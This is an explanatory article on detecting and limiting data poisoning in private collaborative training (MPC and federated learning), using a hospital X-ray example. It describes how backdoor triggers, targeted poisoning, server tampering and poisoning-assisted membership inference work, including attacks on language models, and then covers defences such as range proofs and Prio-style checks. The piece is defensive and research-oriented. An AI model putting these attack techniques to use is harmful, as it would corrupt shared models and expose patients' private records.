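# Checking private training data for poisoning: what hidden input checks and ensembles catch and miss

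## Private training, data poisoning, and what cryptography guarantees

Private collaborative training lets several organisations build one machine-learning model from their combined data without showing that data to one another. More records usually make a better model, but privacy law and commercial caution keep hospitals and banks from pooling theirs. Cryptography offers a way round this because it can hide each contribution during training, but it hides poisoned data equally well. Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves as an attacker wants.

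For example, 20 hospitals might want to train a shared classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine". Each has labelled scans of its own patients but may not hand them over. The hospitals are the participants, meaning anyone who contributes to training. In other projects, the participants are phones or other client devices. One of the hospitals might be dishonest, or an intruder might have gained control of its records.

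### Two ways to train on hidden data

The hospitals could use secure multi-party computation (MPC). *Secure Multiparty Computation (MPC)* (Lindell, 2020) describes MPC as protocols that let parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs while revealing only the output. In machine learning, the hospitals would normally split their data into pieces and send the pieces to a few separately controlled servers, which would run the protocol and train the model.

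The splitting relies on secret sharing, which divides a value into shares that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. Say a hospital wants to share the number 37 among three servers, and everyone agrees to keep only the last two digits of any result. The hospital draws two random numbers, 81 and 64, and sends them to servers A and B. Server C gets 92, because 81 + 64 + 92 = 237, which ends in 37. Servers A and B learn nothing about the secret even if they combine their shares, because each possible secret from 0 to 99 would fit exactly one possible share for server C.

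Now another hospital shares the number 25 as 13, 50 and 62. Each server adds the two shares it holds and keeps the last two digits, which gives 94 at server A, 14 at B and 54 at C. Those add up to 162, and the last two digits are 62, the sum of 37 and 25. The servers have added two numbers that none of them has seen. Multiplication is harder because the product contains terms that mix one server's share with another's, and the servers must exchange masked messages to compute them. But additions and multiplications, with approximations for the remaining functions, are enough to train a model.

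They are slow, though. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) trained a small neural network on pictures of clothing using four servers, and each pass through the data took about 1,392 seconds and 280 gigabytes of traffic between the servers. Training usually needs at least ten passes. The finished model also stays in shares, so no single server ever holds it.

In federated learning, the other main setting, the data never leaves the hospital, even in pieces. A central server sends every hospital the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans and returns the change in each weight, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round.

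Updates contain less information than the scans, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points to attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates alone. Secure aggregation guards against this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a simple version that uses the same arithmetic as the example above. Each hospital splits its update into 20 shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals. Each hospital then adds up the shares it holds and sends the total to the server. The server combines the 20 totals into the sum of all the updates, but it cannot work out any individual update.

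Under MPC, a dishonest hospital submits its data once and has no further part in the training. In federated learning, it takes part in round after round, sees the model each time, and can send any update it likes, including one that no training on real scans would produce.

### What the guarantee covers

Cryptographers define the security of MPC by comparison with an imaginary trusted party. In this "ideal world" every hospital hands its dataset to the trusted party, who computes the agreed function and gives back the result. For training, the result is

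f(D₁, D₂, …, D₂₀),

where f is the training algorithm and D₁ to D₂₀ are the 20 datasets. A protocol is secure if, for every adversary who attacks the real protocol, there exists a simulated adversary in the ideal world whose effects no observer could tell apart from the real ones. Put more loosely, nobody can do more damage to the protocol than they could have done with an honest and incorruptible referee in charge.

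This strong guarantee means that the parties learn only the output, and that the output is the correct function of whatever inputs they submitted. It doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. If hospital 7 relabels its urgent scans as routine, the trusted party trains on the wrong labels, and the real protocol does the same because it reproduces the trusted party's behavior. This isn't a breach under the cryptographic definition, because the attack would have worked just as well in the ideal world.

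Stronger cryptography does not change this. Passive security protects against parties who follow the protocol but snoop, and active security also protects against parties who deviate from it. A hospital that submits poisoned data and then follows every step correctly has not deviated from the protocol. Digital signatures help only a little. With some overhead, the servers can check inside the computation that, for example, a scanner signed each image, but if the hospital writes the labels, it would also sign them.

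Designers of private training systems have generally been open about the gap. For example, *Helen* (2019), a system that trains linear models with active security, treats defences against poisoning as "orthogonal" to its goal, to be added separately. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) studied groups of up to about 20 parties who train through a secure central service, and showed that one malicious party can taint the shared model with contaminated data.

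Chaudhari and colleagues went further and changed the definition of a secure training protocol. Their definition requires the protocol to meet the usual cryptographic standard and the resulting model to classify new inputs correctly, with high probability, even when an adversary has poisoned the data of up to t of the m owners. Cryptography alone can meet the first requirement, but the second depends on how the model learns from data, and no proof about the protocol can establish it.

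### What poisoning can achieve

NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts poisoning largely by what the attacker is after.

An untargeted attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model less accurate overall. The X-ray classifier would start to misjudge scans of every kind. The damage would show up in the ordinary accuracy figures, so the hospitals would probably notice it before they relied on the model.

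A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs that contain no trigger. Hospital 7 might want the model to label certain patients' scans as routine and every other scan correctly. NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". Measuring overall accuracy is a poor way to detect them because a few wrong answers barely change it.

A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only on chosen inputs, usually those containing a pattern called a trigger. For example, a small mark in the corner of an X-ray could make the classifier label the scan "routine" whatever the lungs look like. The attacker doesn't need to choose the victims in advance, because the mark works on any scan. *UTrace* (2024) describes backdoors as the most studied form of poisoning.

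In model poisoning, the attacker submits a manipulated model or update directly, without needing to produce it by training on data, and can pursue any of the aims above. Plain averaging makes this attack powerful because it doesn't limit the size of an update. Each of 20 updates has a weight of one twentieth, but a hospital can offset that by sending an update 20 times too large.

Researchers measure targeted attacks and backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. This rate is most informative alongside the model's accuracy on clean inputs. A backdoor with a high success rate and normal clean accuracy is the worst case for a defender, because testing the model on clean inputs does not reveal that it is compromised.

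Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter at about the same time, and an incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three involved systems that kept updating on material from the public, and none was a private collaboration. NIST attributes the rarity of attacks to the control over training that an attacker needs. That rarity is less reassuring for the 20 hospitals, because every participant in a collaboration has some of that control from the start.

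### One poisoned owner in 20

A 2022 baseline experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues demonstrates the problem most clearly. They divided images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, a standard dataset, among 20 data owners. The owners secret-shared their images to servers, which trained a logistic regression model on all the images with no defence against poisoning. One owner had added 100 poisoned samples, each an image of a 1 labelled as a 7, with a single white pixel in the corner as the trigger.

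The model classified all 100 of the attacker's target samples as 7, while accuracy on clean images stayed at around 98.98%. The researchers found similar results in all four MPC configurations they tried, which used two, three or four servers with passive or active security.

It may seem odd that one owner in 20 could have complete success, but the arithmetic of logistic regression explains it. The model gives every pixel a weight, multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In training, each image shifts the weight of pixel j in proportion to

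(p − y) · xⱼ,

where p is the probability that the model currently gives, y is the label (0 or 1) and xⱼ is the brightness of the pixel. In an ordinary picture of a 1 or a 7 the corner is black, so xⱼ is zero and the image exerts no pull on that weight at all. The 19 honest owners therefore have no influence over the corner pixel, however much data they bring, and the poisoned owner sets its weight alone. The same zero protects the attacker from discovery: on clean test images the corner weight gets multiplied by nothing, and accuracy hardly moves.

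Neural networks have no such formula, but they did no better. In a test with clothing images, ten data owners and a network with three hidden layers, a backdoor planted through one owner's poisoned data again reached 100% success, while accuracy on clean images was about 84%. The figure was the same with three passively secure servers as with four actively secure ones.

The targeted attacks were nearly as successful but easier to notice. On the digits, one owner changed 98% of the chosen predictions when the targets were images that a model would normally classify with confidence, and 94% when they were images it would be unsure about. Test accuracy fell by about 10% and 5% respectively. The paper describes its attacks as stealthy and invisible to standard accuracy metrics, which is fair for the backdoor but overstated for the targeted attacks. An organiser who knew what accuracy to expect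 from two easily separated digits would have reason to be suspicious of a 10% drop.

Digits and clothing are also easy, clean datasets. A pixel that is black in every unpoisoned image is an ideal place to hide a trigger, and real X-rays have noisier corners. Still, the experiment needed only one participant and a modest number of samples. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, and they still count poisoning and backdoors among the main threats to federated learning. They add that uneven data makes these attacks worse, because attackers can exploit the differences between clients. Hospitals with different patients and scanners almost always have uneven data.

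### Why the servers could not see it

The servers in the experiment held every poisoned image, but only in shares. Each share of a pixel is a random number, whatever the pixel's color, so no server could have found the poisoned images by searching its own shares. If the servers had pooled enough shares to look, they would have exposed every honest owner's data too. Secure aggregation leaves the federated server in much the same position, because it sees only the sum of 20 updates and cannot inspect the poisoned one.

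Most ordinary defences against poisoning require the defender to inspect individual records or updates. NIST describes data sanitisation, in which the defender removes suspicious records before training. One early method tests each record and drops it if adding it to the training set lowers accuracy. Others look for outliers, or for records that form their own cluster inside the model. In federated learning, defenders compare the updates and discard those that look unusual.

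Private training prevents even routine data checks. According to NIST's 2024 post *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, the organisation that trains the model cannot assess the quality of the data or confirm that it has the right format. It also cannot always tell a malicious participant from an honest one with poor records. The post draws on interviews with winners of a prize competition that the British and American governments ran for this kind of technology. The competition used clean data and did not require entrants to defend against participants who submitted poisoned data.

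In principle, the defender could run the ordinary defences under encryption, because MPC can compute any function, including one that searches for outliers. The main obstacle is the computing resources this would take. Lycklama and colleagues judge these demands prohibitive for existing defences in federated learning once the updates are hidden, because the defences would require general-purpose MPC among all the clients. A hidden check also returns only what it was programmed to compute, so an analyst can't notice something strange in the data and follow it up.

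The ordinary defences have weaknesses even when the data is visible. According to NIST, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a large part of the training data than when the poison is sparse and stealthy, and determined attackers can get past the rules that filter updates. Even if a defender managed to run all of these methods in MPC, they would still miss the same attacks and would need far more computing resources.

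What remains is a set of partial measures that can operate on hidden contributions or around them. They follow in this order:

1. Name the adversary. The hospitals decide how many participants and how many servers may be dishonest, and what those parties can do. Later guarantees hold only within these limits.
2. Secure the computation, so that a dishonest server or participant cannot alter the training once the inputs are in.
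3. Require each participant to prove that its hidden contribution is well formed and within a stated bound. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish this and reveal nothing else about the contribution.
4. Test how the hidden contributions behave, because one of acceptable size can still carry a backdoor.
5. Train separate models and let them vote. This is the approach of SafeNet, the defence that Chaudhari and colleagues propose, and it limits a poisoned owner to one vote.
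6. Allow for collusion, and work out what the bounds, tests and votes are still worth when several hospitals act together.
7. Attack the combined defence in trials before relying on it, and prepare to trace a bad prediction back to the participant whose data caused it, which is the purpose of *UTrace*.

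## Deciding who may cheat, and protecting the computation itself

A defence against poisoning works only against the attackers its designers had in mind, so the 20 hospitals need to write down who might cheat, and how, before they compare defences. They also need to protect the training computation, because a dishonest server can plant a backdoor even when every hospital submits honest data.

### Writing down the adversary

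One choice is what a dishonest participant can submit. The agreed training algorithm limits what an attacker can do to the model by submitting only data, whereas an attacker who can submit an update chooses its numbers directly. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on language models that succeeded in up to 100% of cases when the attacker manipulated the training itself, and in up to 86% when the attacker could only add data. The data-only attacker also needed a similar model on which to prepare the poison. A data-only rule therefore helps, though in this case not by much. MPC does not guarantee such a rule. In SafeNet, the owners train their own models and submit those in shares, so a dishonest owner can submit any model it likes.

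Up to t of the m participants may be poisoned, and up to T of the N servers may be corrupt. Chaudhari and colleagues let a single adversary control both groups and coordinate the poisoned participants. This is prudent, particularly if some of the hospitals also run servers, because one dishonest hospital then counts towards both t and T. Poisoning generally gets easier as t grows, and hospitals that collude can sometimes carry out attacks that none of them could alone. The adversary picks its servers before the protocol starts, so the model doesn't cover an intruder who breaks into one server after another over several months.

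The length of the attack also matters, because a hospital that submits its data once has to guess how that data will affect training, while a federated client sees the model in every round and can adjust. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between an attacker who knows every client's update and one who knows only the updates of the clients it controls. Secure aggregation should limit the attacker to the updates of its own clients, although each new version of the shared model still reveals some information about the others.

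Finally, the attacker may want to cause wrong predictions or to learn about other people's data. Most research on poisoning is about the first goal, but poisoning can also make a model reveal whose records it was trained on. A project that exists to keep patients' records private has to consider both.

The hospitals' statement might read: "Up to three of the 20 hospitals coordinate and submit poisoned data. The same attacker controls one of the four servers and may make it depart from the protocol. Each hospital submits data once. The attacker wants to change diagnoses or find out whose scans are in the training set." If a fourth hospital or a second server cheats, any proof that relies on these numbers no longer applies.

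### One definition for servers and data owners

The usual definition of MPC security, which compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party, covers the servers. Chaudhari and colleagues keep it for an adversary who corrupts up to T of the N servers. They add that the trained model must classify new inputs correctly, with high probability, when the same adversary has also poisoned up to t of the m owners. They also specify what the trusted party does when some of the data may be poisoned. It receives a dataset Dᵢ and an auxiliary input aᵢ from each owner, computes

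O = f(D₁, …, Dₘ, a₁, …, aₘ),

and gives the servers shares of O. The auxiliary input leaves room for designs in which owners submit more than data. In SafeNet it is the owner's own trained model.The usual definition takes the function f as given. Under the extended one, the designer must also show that f withstands t poisoned datasets, which requires assumptions about the data and the honest owners' models that a cryptographic proof would not need.

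The definition does not specify which new inputs count. The backdoored digit classifier in the baseline experiment labeled almost 99% of clean images correctly, so it would pass if "new inputs" meant ordinary images and fail only if they included images with the trigger. The researchers plainly intend to rule such a model out, but hospitals that adopt the definition should state which inputs they mean, including rare and manipulated ones.

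The definition also has limits that the researchers acknowledge. It assumes that poisoned owners do not interfere with the protocol after sharing their inputs. The written proofs treat the corrupt servers as passive, though the researchers remark that the proofs extend to active ones. Neither requirement restricts what an outsider can learn by querying the finished model, although the researchers describe a stronger adversary who tries to learn from such queries.

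### A backdoor with no poisoned data

If the protocol has only passive security, a corrupt server can interfere with the training even when all 20 hospitals are honest and every scan has the right label.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC* (2020), Escudero, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether a server that breaks the protocol's rules could produce the effect of poisoned data when nobody had tampered with the inputs. They assumed that most of the servers were honest. In many passively secure protocols, a server that breaks the rules still cannot read the shared values, but it can introduce errors into some of the arithmetic. The researchers used such errors to plant a one-pixel backdoor in a support vector machine, a simple classifier that, like logistic regression, gives every pixel a weight.

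| Dataset | Test accuracy, honest training | Backdoor accuracy, honest training | Test accuracy, tampered training | Backdoor accuracy, tampered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | 99.1% | 1.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50% | 0.1% | 57.6% | 100% |

Backdoor accuracy means the attack success rate. On the digits it rose from 1.9% to 99.8%, and the tampered model also did slightly better on clean images. Anyone who chose between the two models on test accuracy would have picked the one with the backdoor. The results on photographs are weaker evidence because the untampered model was already poor. If that task also had two classes, as the form of the classifier suggests, an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

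Like the white corner pixel in the poisoned digits, the attack exploits a point where clean images hardly vary. Escudero and colleagues suggest countering it with principal component analysis, which re-expresses the data in terms of its main directions of variation and can discard the rest. This would leave the attacker fewer unused directions in which to hide a backdoor. When they wrote, they were still looking for an efficient way to run the analysis in MPC, and they presented the whole study as work in progress.

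### Whether an accuracy test is enough

Many private training systems offer only passive security because it is more efficient, and there is a reasonable argument for accepting it. A server that tampers blindly with shared values will probably spoil the model. The servers can check for this by running the finished model on examples with known answers, using an actively secure protocol for the check alone. This adds little computation because testing a model takes much less work than training one. If the servers belong to established companies, the risk of being caught should deter them from tampering.

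Escudero and colleagues put forward much of this argument. They found that a cheating server could easily make the output wrong but seemed to have much more trouble breaking privacy, and they thought passive security might sometimes be enough. They also noted that the result of the check reveals one bit of information about the training data, which should be fairly harmless with a large dataset. But the argument is flawed because an accuracy test detects only tampering that lowers accuracy, and their own backdoored digit model would have passed.

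Five years later, the same four researchers took the opposite position. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) conclude that a server can corrupt a model trained with passive security, or make it leak private training data, with almost no risk of detection. This also undermines the argument that concern for reputation will keep companies honest, since a test would be unlikely to catch their tampering. Even a failed test would not show which server was responsible.

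The evidence is limited because Jagielski and colleagues simulated the attacks on unencrypted data and used small models, though they expect the results to carry over to larger ones. Not every attack was stealthy. The one that recovered training images almost exactly also reduced the model to random guessing, so an accuracy test would catch it. If the servers ran the test before anyone saw the model, they could discard the model without exposing the images. The test is therefore worth running, but it can't replace a protocol that prevents tampering.

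Jagielski and colleagues also consider compromises between passive and active security. Applying active security to one small step, which takes less than 1% of the computing time, would stop some of their attacks but not the backdoors. Another idea is to check a random fraction α of the multiplications. If a server has tampered with p of them, it escapes with probability

(1 − α)ᵖ.

One of the simulated attacks altered about 1.5 million multiplications. Checking one in 50,000 at random would almost certainly expose it, since the chance of missing every alteration is (1 − 0.00002)^1,500,000, or about one in ten trillion. But the researchers expect that an attacker could succeed with far fewer alterations. With 1,000, the same check would miss the attack 98% of the time. The researchers also don't know how to build a protocol that checks a random sample efficiently without revealing to the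 attacker in advance which multiplications it will check.

### What active security costs

The dependable remedy is to use active security throughout training, so that the protocol blocks a server's attempts to alter the computation. Chaudhari and colleagues timed ordinary MPC training, without SafeNet, under both kinds of security. The table gives their times in seconds for one pass through the training data. They reported three-server active timings for only two of the six models.

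| Model and data | Three servers, passive | Three servers, active | Four servers, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits 1 and 7 | 2.63 | 32.54 | 5.28 |
| Small neural network, income records | 8.72 | 223.15 | 18.54 |
| Logistic regression, all ten digits | 243.55 | – | 588.42 |
| Network with one hidden layer, clothing | 382.34 | – | 869.12 |
| Network with two hidden layers, clothing | 474.66 | – | 1,099.06 |
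| Network with three hidden layers, clothing | 565.45 | – | 1,392.46 |

With three servers, active security took 12 times as long as passive security on the digits and 26 times as long on the income records. With a fourth server, it took 2 to 2.5 times as long as passive security on three servers, and the traffic slightly less than doubled. For the largest network, ten passes would take about 94 minutes with passive security and just under four hours with active security on four servers. That seems a modest increase for a model that doctors will rely on. However, an X-ray classifier would be much larger than any of these networks, and the researchers ran their tests over a fast local network.

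The timings do not reflect the added risk of collusion that comes with a fourth server. Both active protocols tolerate one corrupt server, but neither gives any guarantee if two collude, and going from three servers to four raises the number of possible colluding pairs from three to six. The hospitals also have to find another operator who is independent of the rest. Using only two servers is much slower, even with passive security. Each pass on the digits 1 and 7 took about 152 seconds, nearly five times as long as with three servers and active security, because a two-server protocol can't rely on an honest majority and needs slower cryptography instead.

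Other measurements show that the overhead of active security depends heavily on the setting. Escudero and colleagues cited a factor of about four for making predictions and expected a bigger gap for training. That held for three servers but not for four. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compared passive and active security for checking a trained network with two servers. Active security increased the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. A passive protocol designed for that one task needed only 4.3 seconds, so specialised active protocols may also be much faster than general-purpose ones, but the researchers have yet to build one.

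### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

Active security stops a server from altering the training, but a hospital can still submit poisoned data and use it to attack the other hospitals' privacy. The simplest such attack is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. For example, if the hospitals had trained a model only on patients with tuberculosis, learning that someone's scan was included would reveal their diagnosis.

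Membership inference works because a model tends to be more confident about records it has trained on. The difference is usually small for a typical record and larger for an unusual one. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can use poisoning to make a typical record behave like an unusual one, so that its presence in the honest data affects the model much more. The attacker needs to know the target record, or a similar one, and to add a few records to the training set once. After that, it only has to query the finished model.

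In one experiment on CIFAR-10, adding eight poisoned records to a training set of 25,000 raised the share of members that a membership inference attack identified from 7% to 59%, with false alarms for only 0.1% of non-members. The proportional increase was largest among the 5% of members that had been hardest to identify, where the attack's success rate rose from 0.1% to 43%. A patient with an unremarkable scan would normally have little to fear from membership inference, but poisoning removes that protection.

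Tramèr and colleagues also tested a case that resembles MPC between two hospitals. One party supplied half of the training data and tried to expose all of the other party's records at once. Without poisoning, an attacker who recognised half of those records also wrongly flagged 24% of records that were not in the training set. Poisoning reduced this false-alarm rate to 3%.

The researchers say their results call into question the relevance of cryptographic privacy guarantees for machine learning. The guarantees still hold in the strict sense, because the servers learn nothing beyond the agreed output. But one party can secretly make that output more revealing while following the protocol exactly, so active security does not prevent it.

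The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise during training. The limit holds even if the rest of the dataset is poisoned. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler substitute that only caps each record's contribution to the training error. A moderate cap greatly weakened the poisoning but left ordinary membership inference effective. A very tight cap reduced ordinary inference almost to chance, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

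Later work has extended these attacks to other kinds of training. *TabPATE* (2026) examined models that make predictions from a table of examples supplied with each query. Adding 20 poisoned copies of a record raised the average membership inference score from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. In federated learning, Mo and colleagues found that clients who manipulate their updates over many rounds can discover which records other clients hold. The attack got past every robust aggregation rule they tested, although these rules try to discount suspicious updates, and it could cause the server to discard honest ones. Their defence reduced the attack's accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

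Al Mamun and colleagues tried to recover the contents of records, not just their membership. Their attacker controls a single federated client and knows only the format of a secret, such as a social security number on a standard form. By poisoning a shared language model, the attacker recovered up to 100% of the secrets held by honest clients. Differential privacy stopped the model from writing out the secrets, but the attacker could still test candidate secrets by comparing how well the model predicted each one. Blocking this second method took enough noise to seriously damage the model.

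This counts against the common habit of choosing a weak privacy setting and hoping that real attacks will fall well short of the theoretical worst case. It doesn't refute the mathematics of differential privacy, which promises strong protection only when the noise is large enough. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, had already warned against this habit for projects that start from a pretrained model, one that somebody else has trained on other data. They showed that the model's supplier can tamper with it in a way that lets them reconstruct individual records that users later train it on. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, found that tampered starting models also make membership inference much more effective.

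Hospitals would often start from a pretrained model because it reduces the data and computing time they need. Their written description of the adversary should include the supplier of that model, even though the supplier contributes no scans and runs no server. Chaudhari and colleagues state that the guarantees of the SafeNet version built on a shared pretrained model hold only if nobody has tampered with that model beforehand.

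## Proving that a hidden contribution is well formed and bounded

Active security makes the servers train correctly on whatever the hospitals submit, but it sets no limit on what they submit. A pixel's brightness normally runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If hospital 7 shares an image with a corner pixel of brightness 1,000, that image can shift the corner pixel's weight in a logistic regression model a thousand times as much as a white pixel would. The equivalent in federated learning is an update 20 times too large.

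Private input validation stops both tricks by checking that a hidden contribution satisfies a public rule, called the validity rule, without revealing the contribution. For scans, the rule might require every pixel to lie between 0 and 1 and every label to be either "urgent" or "routine". For updates, it is usually a norm bound, which limits the update's size. The size can be the update's length, called the L2 norm, or its largest entry in absolute value, called the L-infinity norm. The update (3, −2, 1) has an L2 norm of √(9 + 4 + 1), or about 3.7, and an L-infinity norm of 3.

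The designs use quite different cryptography but follow much the same sequence. The organiser publishes the rule. Each hospital fixes its contribution in hidden form, by committing to it or splitting it into shares, and supplies a proof that the hidden values obey the rule. One or more verifiers check the proofs and exclude any contribution whose proof fails.

### A three-number update, step by step

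Suppose the model has only three weights, hospital 7's update is (3, −2, 1), and no update may be longer than 5. The sum of the squares of the update's entries must then be at most 25. Real updates contain fractions, so Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, first rounds them to whole numbers of 8 or 16 bits. In their tests, rounding reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

Hospital 7 starts by committing to each entry. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the value, and the hospital cannot change the value afterwards. A common kind, the Pedersen commitment, hides a number w as

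gʷ · hʳ,

where r is a random number that the hospital keeps secret. The public values g and h belong to a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise a value to a power but infeasible to work back from the result to the exponent. When the server multiplies two commitments, the exponents add up, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the two hidden numbers. The server can therefore add numbers that it cannot see.

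The hospital also commits to the squares 9, 4 and 1, and proves that each commitment contains the square of the matching entry. This is fairly easy because raising gʷ · hʳ to the power w turns the exponent of g into w². The hospital only has to show that it knows a number w that opens the commitment to the entry, and that raising this commitment to the power w gives the commitment to the square, apart from a random power of h.

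The server multiplies the three commitments to the squares and obtains a commitment to 14, without learning that the number is 14. Hospital 7 now needs a range proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies in a stated interval. It can write 14 in binary as 01110, commit to each of the five digits, and prove that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number. That shows the number is between 0 and 31. To lower the limit to 25, the hospital does the same for 25 − 14 = 11. A hospital with the update (4, −3, 1) could not complete this second proof, because its squares add up to 26 and five binary digits cannot represent 25 − 26 = −1. An honest hospital with that update would have scaled it down before committing.

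An oversized update can still pass this test because these systems calculate within a fixed range of numbers and wrap around at the end of it, like the secret-sharing example that kept only the last two digits. In two-digit arithmetic the square of 10 is 00, so the update (10, 0, 0) would pass at twice the permitted length. RoFL prevents this by also making each client prove that every entry is within the bound. In the example, the squares of three entries between −5 and 5 add up to at most 75, which is too small to wrap around. The extra check doesn't reject any honest hospital's update, since an entry outside that range would already break the length rule.

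| | Hospital 7 knows | The server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 3, −2, 1 | Three commitments, and proof that each entry is between −5 and 5 |
| Squares | 9, 4, 1 | Three more commitments, and proof that they match the entries |
| Sum of squares | 14 | A commitment that the server calculates itself |
| Result | Length of about 3.7 | Length of at most 5 |

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a neater method for the length. Every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares, and no negative number is. Hospital 7 has 11 to spare, and 11 = 3² + 1² + 1² + 0², so it commits to 3, 1, 1 and 0 and proves that

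3² + (−2)² + 1² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0² = 25.

If the update were too long, no four numbers would complete the equation. The hospital must still prove that all the numbers are small enough not to wrap around, but a less demanding, approximate proof is enough because the system's number range is enormous.

All these proofs depend on a random challenge that the hospital cannot predict when it makes its commitments. For example, to check that two lists of numbers are equal, a verifier can treat them as the coefficients of two polynomials and compare the polynomials at one random point. If the lists have ℓ entries and the system uses q different numbers, unequal lists pass with a probability of at most ℓ/q. In Armadillo, q has 253 binary digits, so even unequal lists of 16,000 entries would never pass in practice. The hospital normally derives the challenge by hashing its own commitments, which saves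 a round of messages and prevents it from choosing a convenient challenge.

### Checking shares between several servers

Hospitals that already split their data into secret shares across several servers don't need commitments, because the shares fix the contribution. Each server can add its shares of the squared entries by itself. Checking the squares is harder because multiplying shared values requires the servers to communicate, and an update may have hundreds of thousands of entries.

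Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh solved this in *Prio* in 2017 by giving most of the work to the client. Hospital 7 knows its own numbers, so it can do the multiplications and send the servers shares of the answers. To prove that the answers are right, it finds the polynomial that takes the values 3, −2 and 1 at the points 1, 2 and 3, which is

f(x) = 4x² − 17x + 16,

and shares the coefficients of its square, h(x) = f(x)², as well. The servers read the claimed squares off h at the points 1, 2 and 3. They then pick another point at random, say 4, and check that h(4) equals f(4) squared. Here f(4) is 12 and h(4) is 144, so the proof passes. If the hospital had lied about even one square, h would be a different polynomial from f², and two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than four points. With a large range of points to choose from, the lie would almost certainly fail. The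 servers perform a single multiplication on shares however long the update is. In the full protocol, the client also mixes in random values so that the test reveals nothing about f.

This check adds little overhead, and the updates remain private as long as one server is honest and does not pool its shares with the others. However, in Prio's basic form, a single dishonest server can help an invalid contribution pass. The 20 hospitals assumed that one of their four servers might be corrupt, so they would need to run the check inside an actively secure protocol. They already plan to use such a protocol for training, so the extra work should be small compared with the training itself.

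*PRECAD* (2021) applies the idea to federated learning with two servers. The servers hold each client's update as shares, check that it is within a bound, and then add the noise that differential privacy requires. Adding noise centrally distorts the model less than having every client add its own.

Specifications for this family of methods were still in draft in mid-2025. A research group of the Internet Research Task Force has drafted one for "verifiable distributed aggregation functions", which includes a direct descendant of Prio, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has drafted the protocol that carries the messages. Apple and Google used Prio to collect statistics from their Covid-19 exposure notification system, and Mozilla has tried this type of system for measurements in Firefox. These deployments show that the method works at scale, but they collect counts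 and totals, which are far shorter than model updates.

Federated learning researchers tend to doubt that companies can meet the trust requirement. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with people in the industry that organisations have struggled to set up non-colluding servers, even when an outside non-profit runs one. Ma and colleagues add that a company that runs all the servers can rarely isolate them from one another. Both arguments are about a technology company and its customers' phones. Twenty hospitals that don't fully trust one another are in a better position, because several of them could each run a server.

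### One server, and why it must check the masks

With a single server, there is no other server to hold the remaining shares, so the clients have to prove to it directly that their updates are well formed and bounded. RoFL adds these proofs to a common form of secure aggregation that uses masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masked updates look random, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

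Suppose three hospitals mask the first entry of their updates. Hospital 7 adds 40, hospital 8 adds 15 and hospital 9 subtracts 55, so the masks sum to zero. Hospital 7's entry is 3, and it has a valid proof that this is within the bound. But if it adds 60 instead of 40, the masks no longer cancel and the total is 20 too high, as if hospital 7 had submitted an entry of 23. A proof about the update alone therefore doesn't limit how much a hospital can change the total, because an attacker can put the excess into the mask.

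The obvious remedy is for each client to prove that it generated its mask correctly. Lycklama and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive, since generating a mask involves exchanging keys with other clients and running a random number generator many times. They realised that the server only needs to know that the masks add up to the right total. In RoFL the mask doubles as the random number r in the commitment, and each client sends a pair,

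(gʷ · hʳ, gʳ).

A short proof shows that r is the same in both halves. The server multiplies all the second halves together, which gives g raised to the sum of the masks that the clients actually used. It compares this with the total mask specified by the aggregation protocol for removal. If the two match, the server can remove the masks from the product of the first halves and recover the sum of the updates.

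*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach. Each client commits separately to its update and its mask, and proves that the masked update it sent is the sum of the two. The server and clients then check together that the total mask agrees with the commitments.

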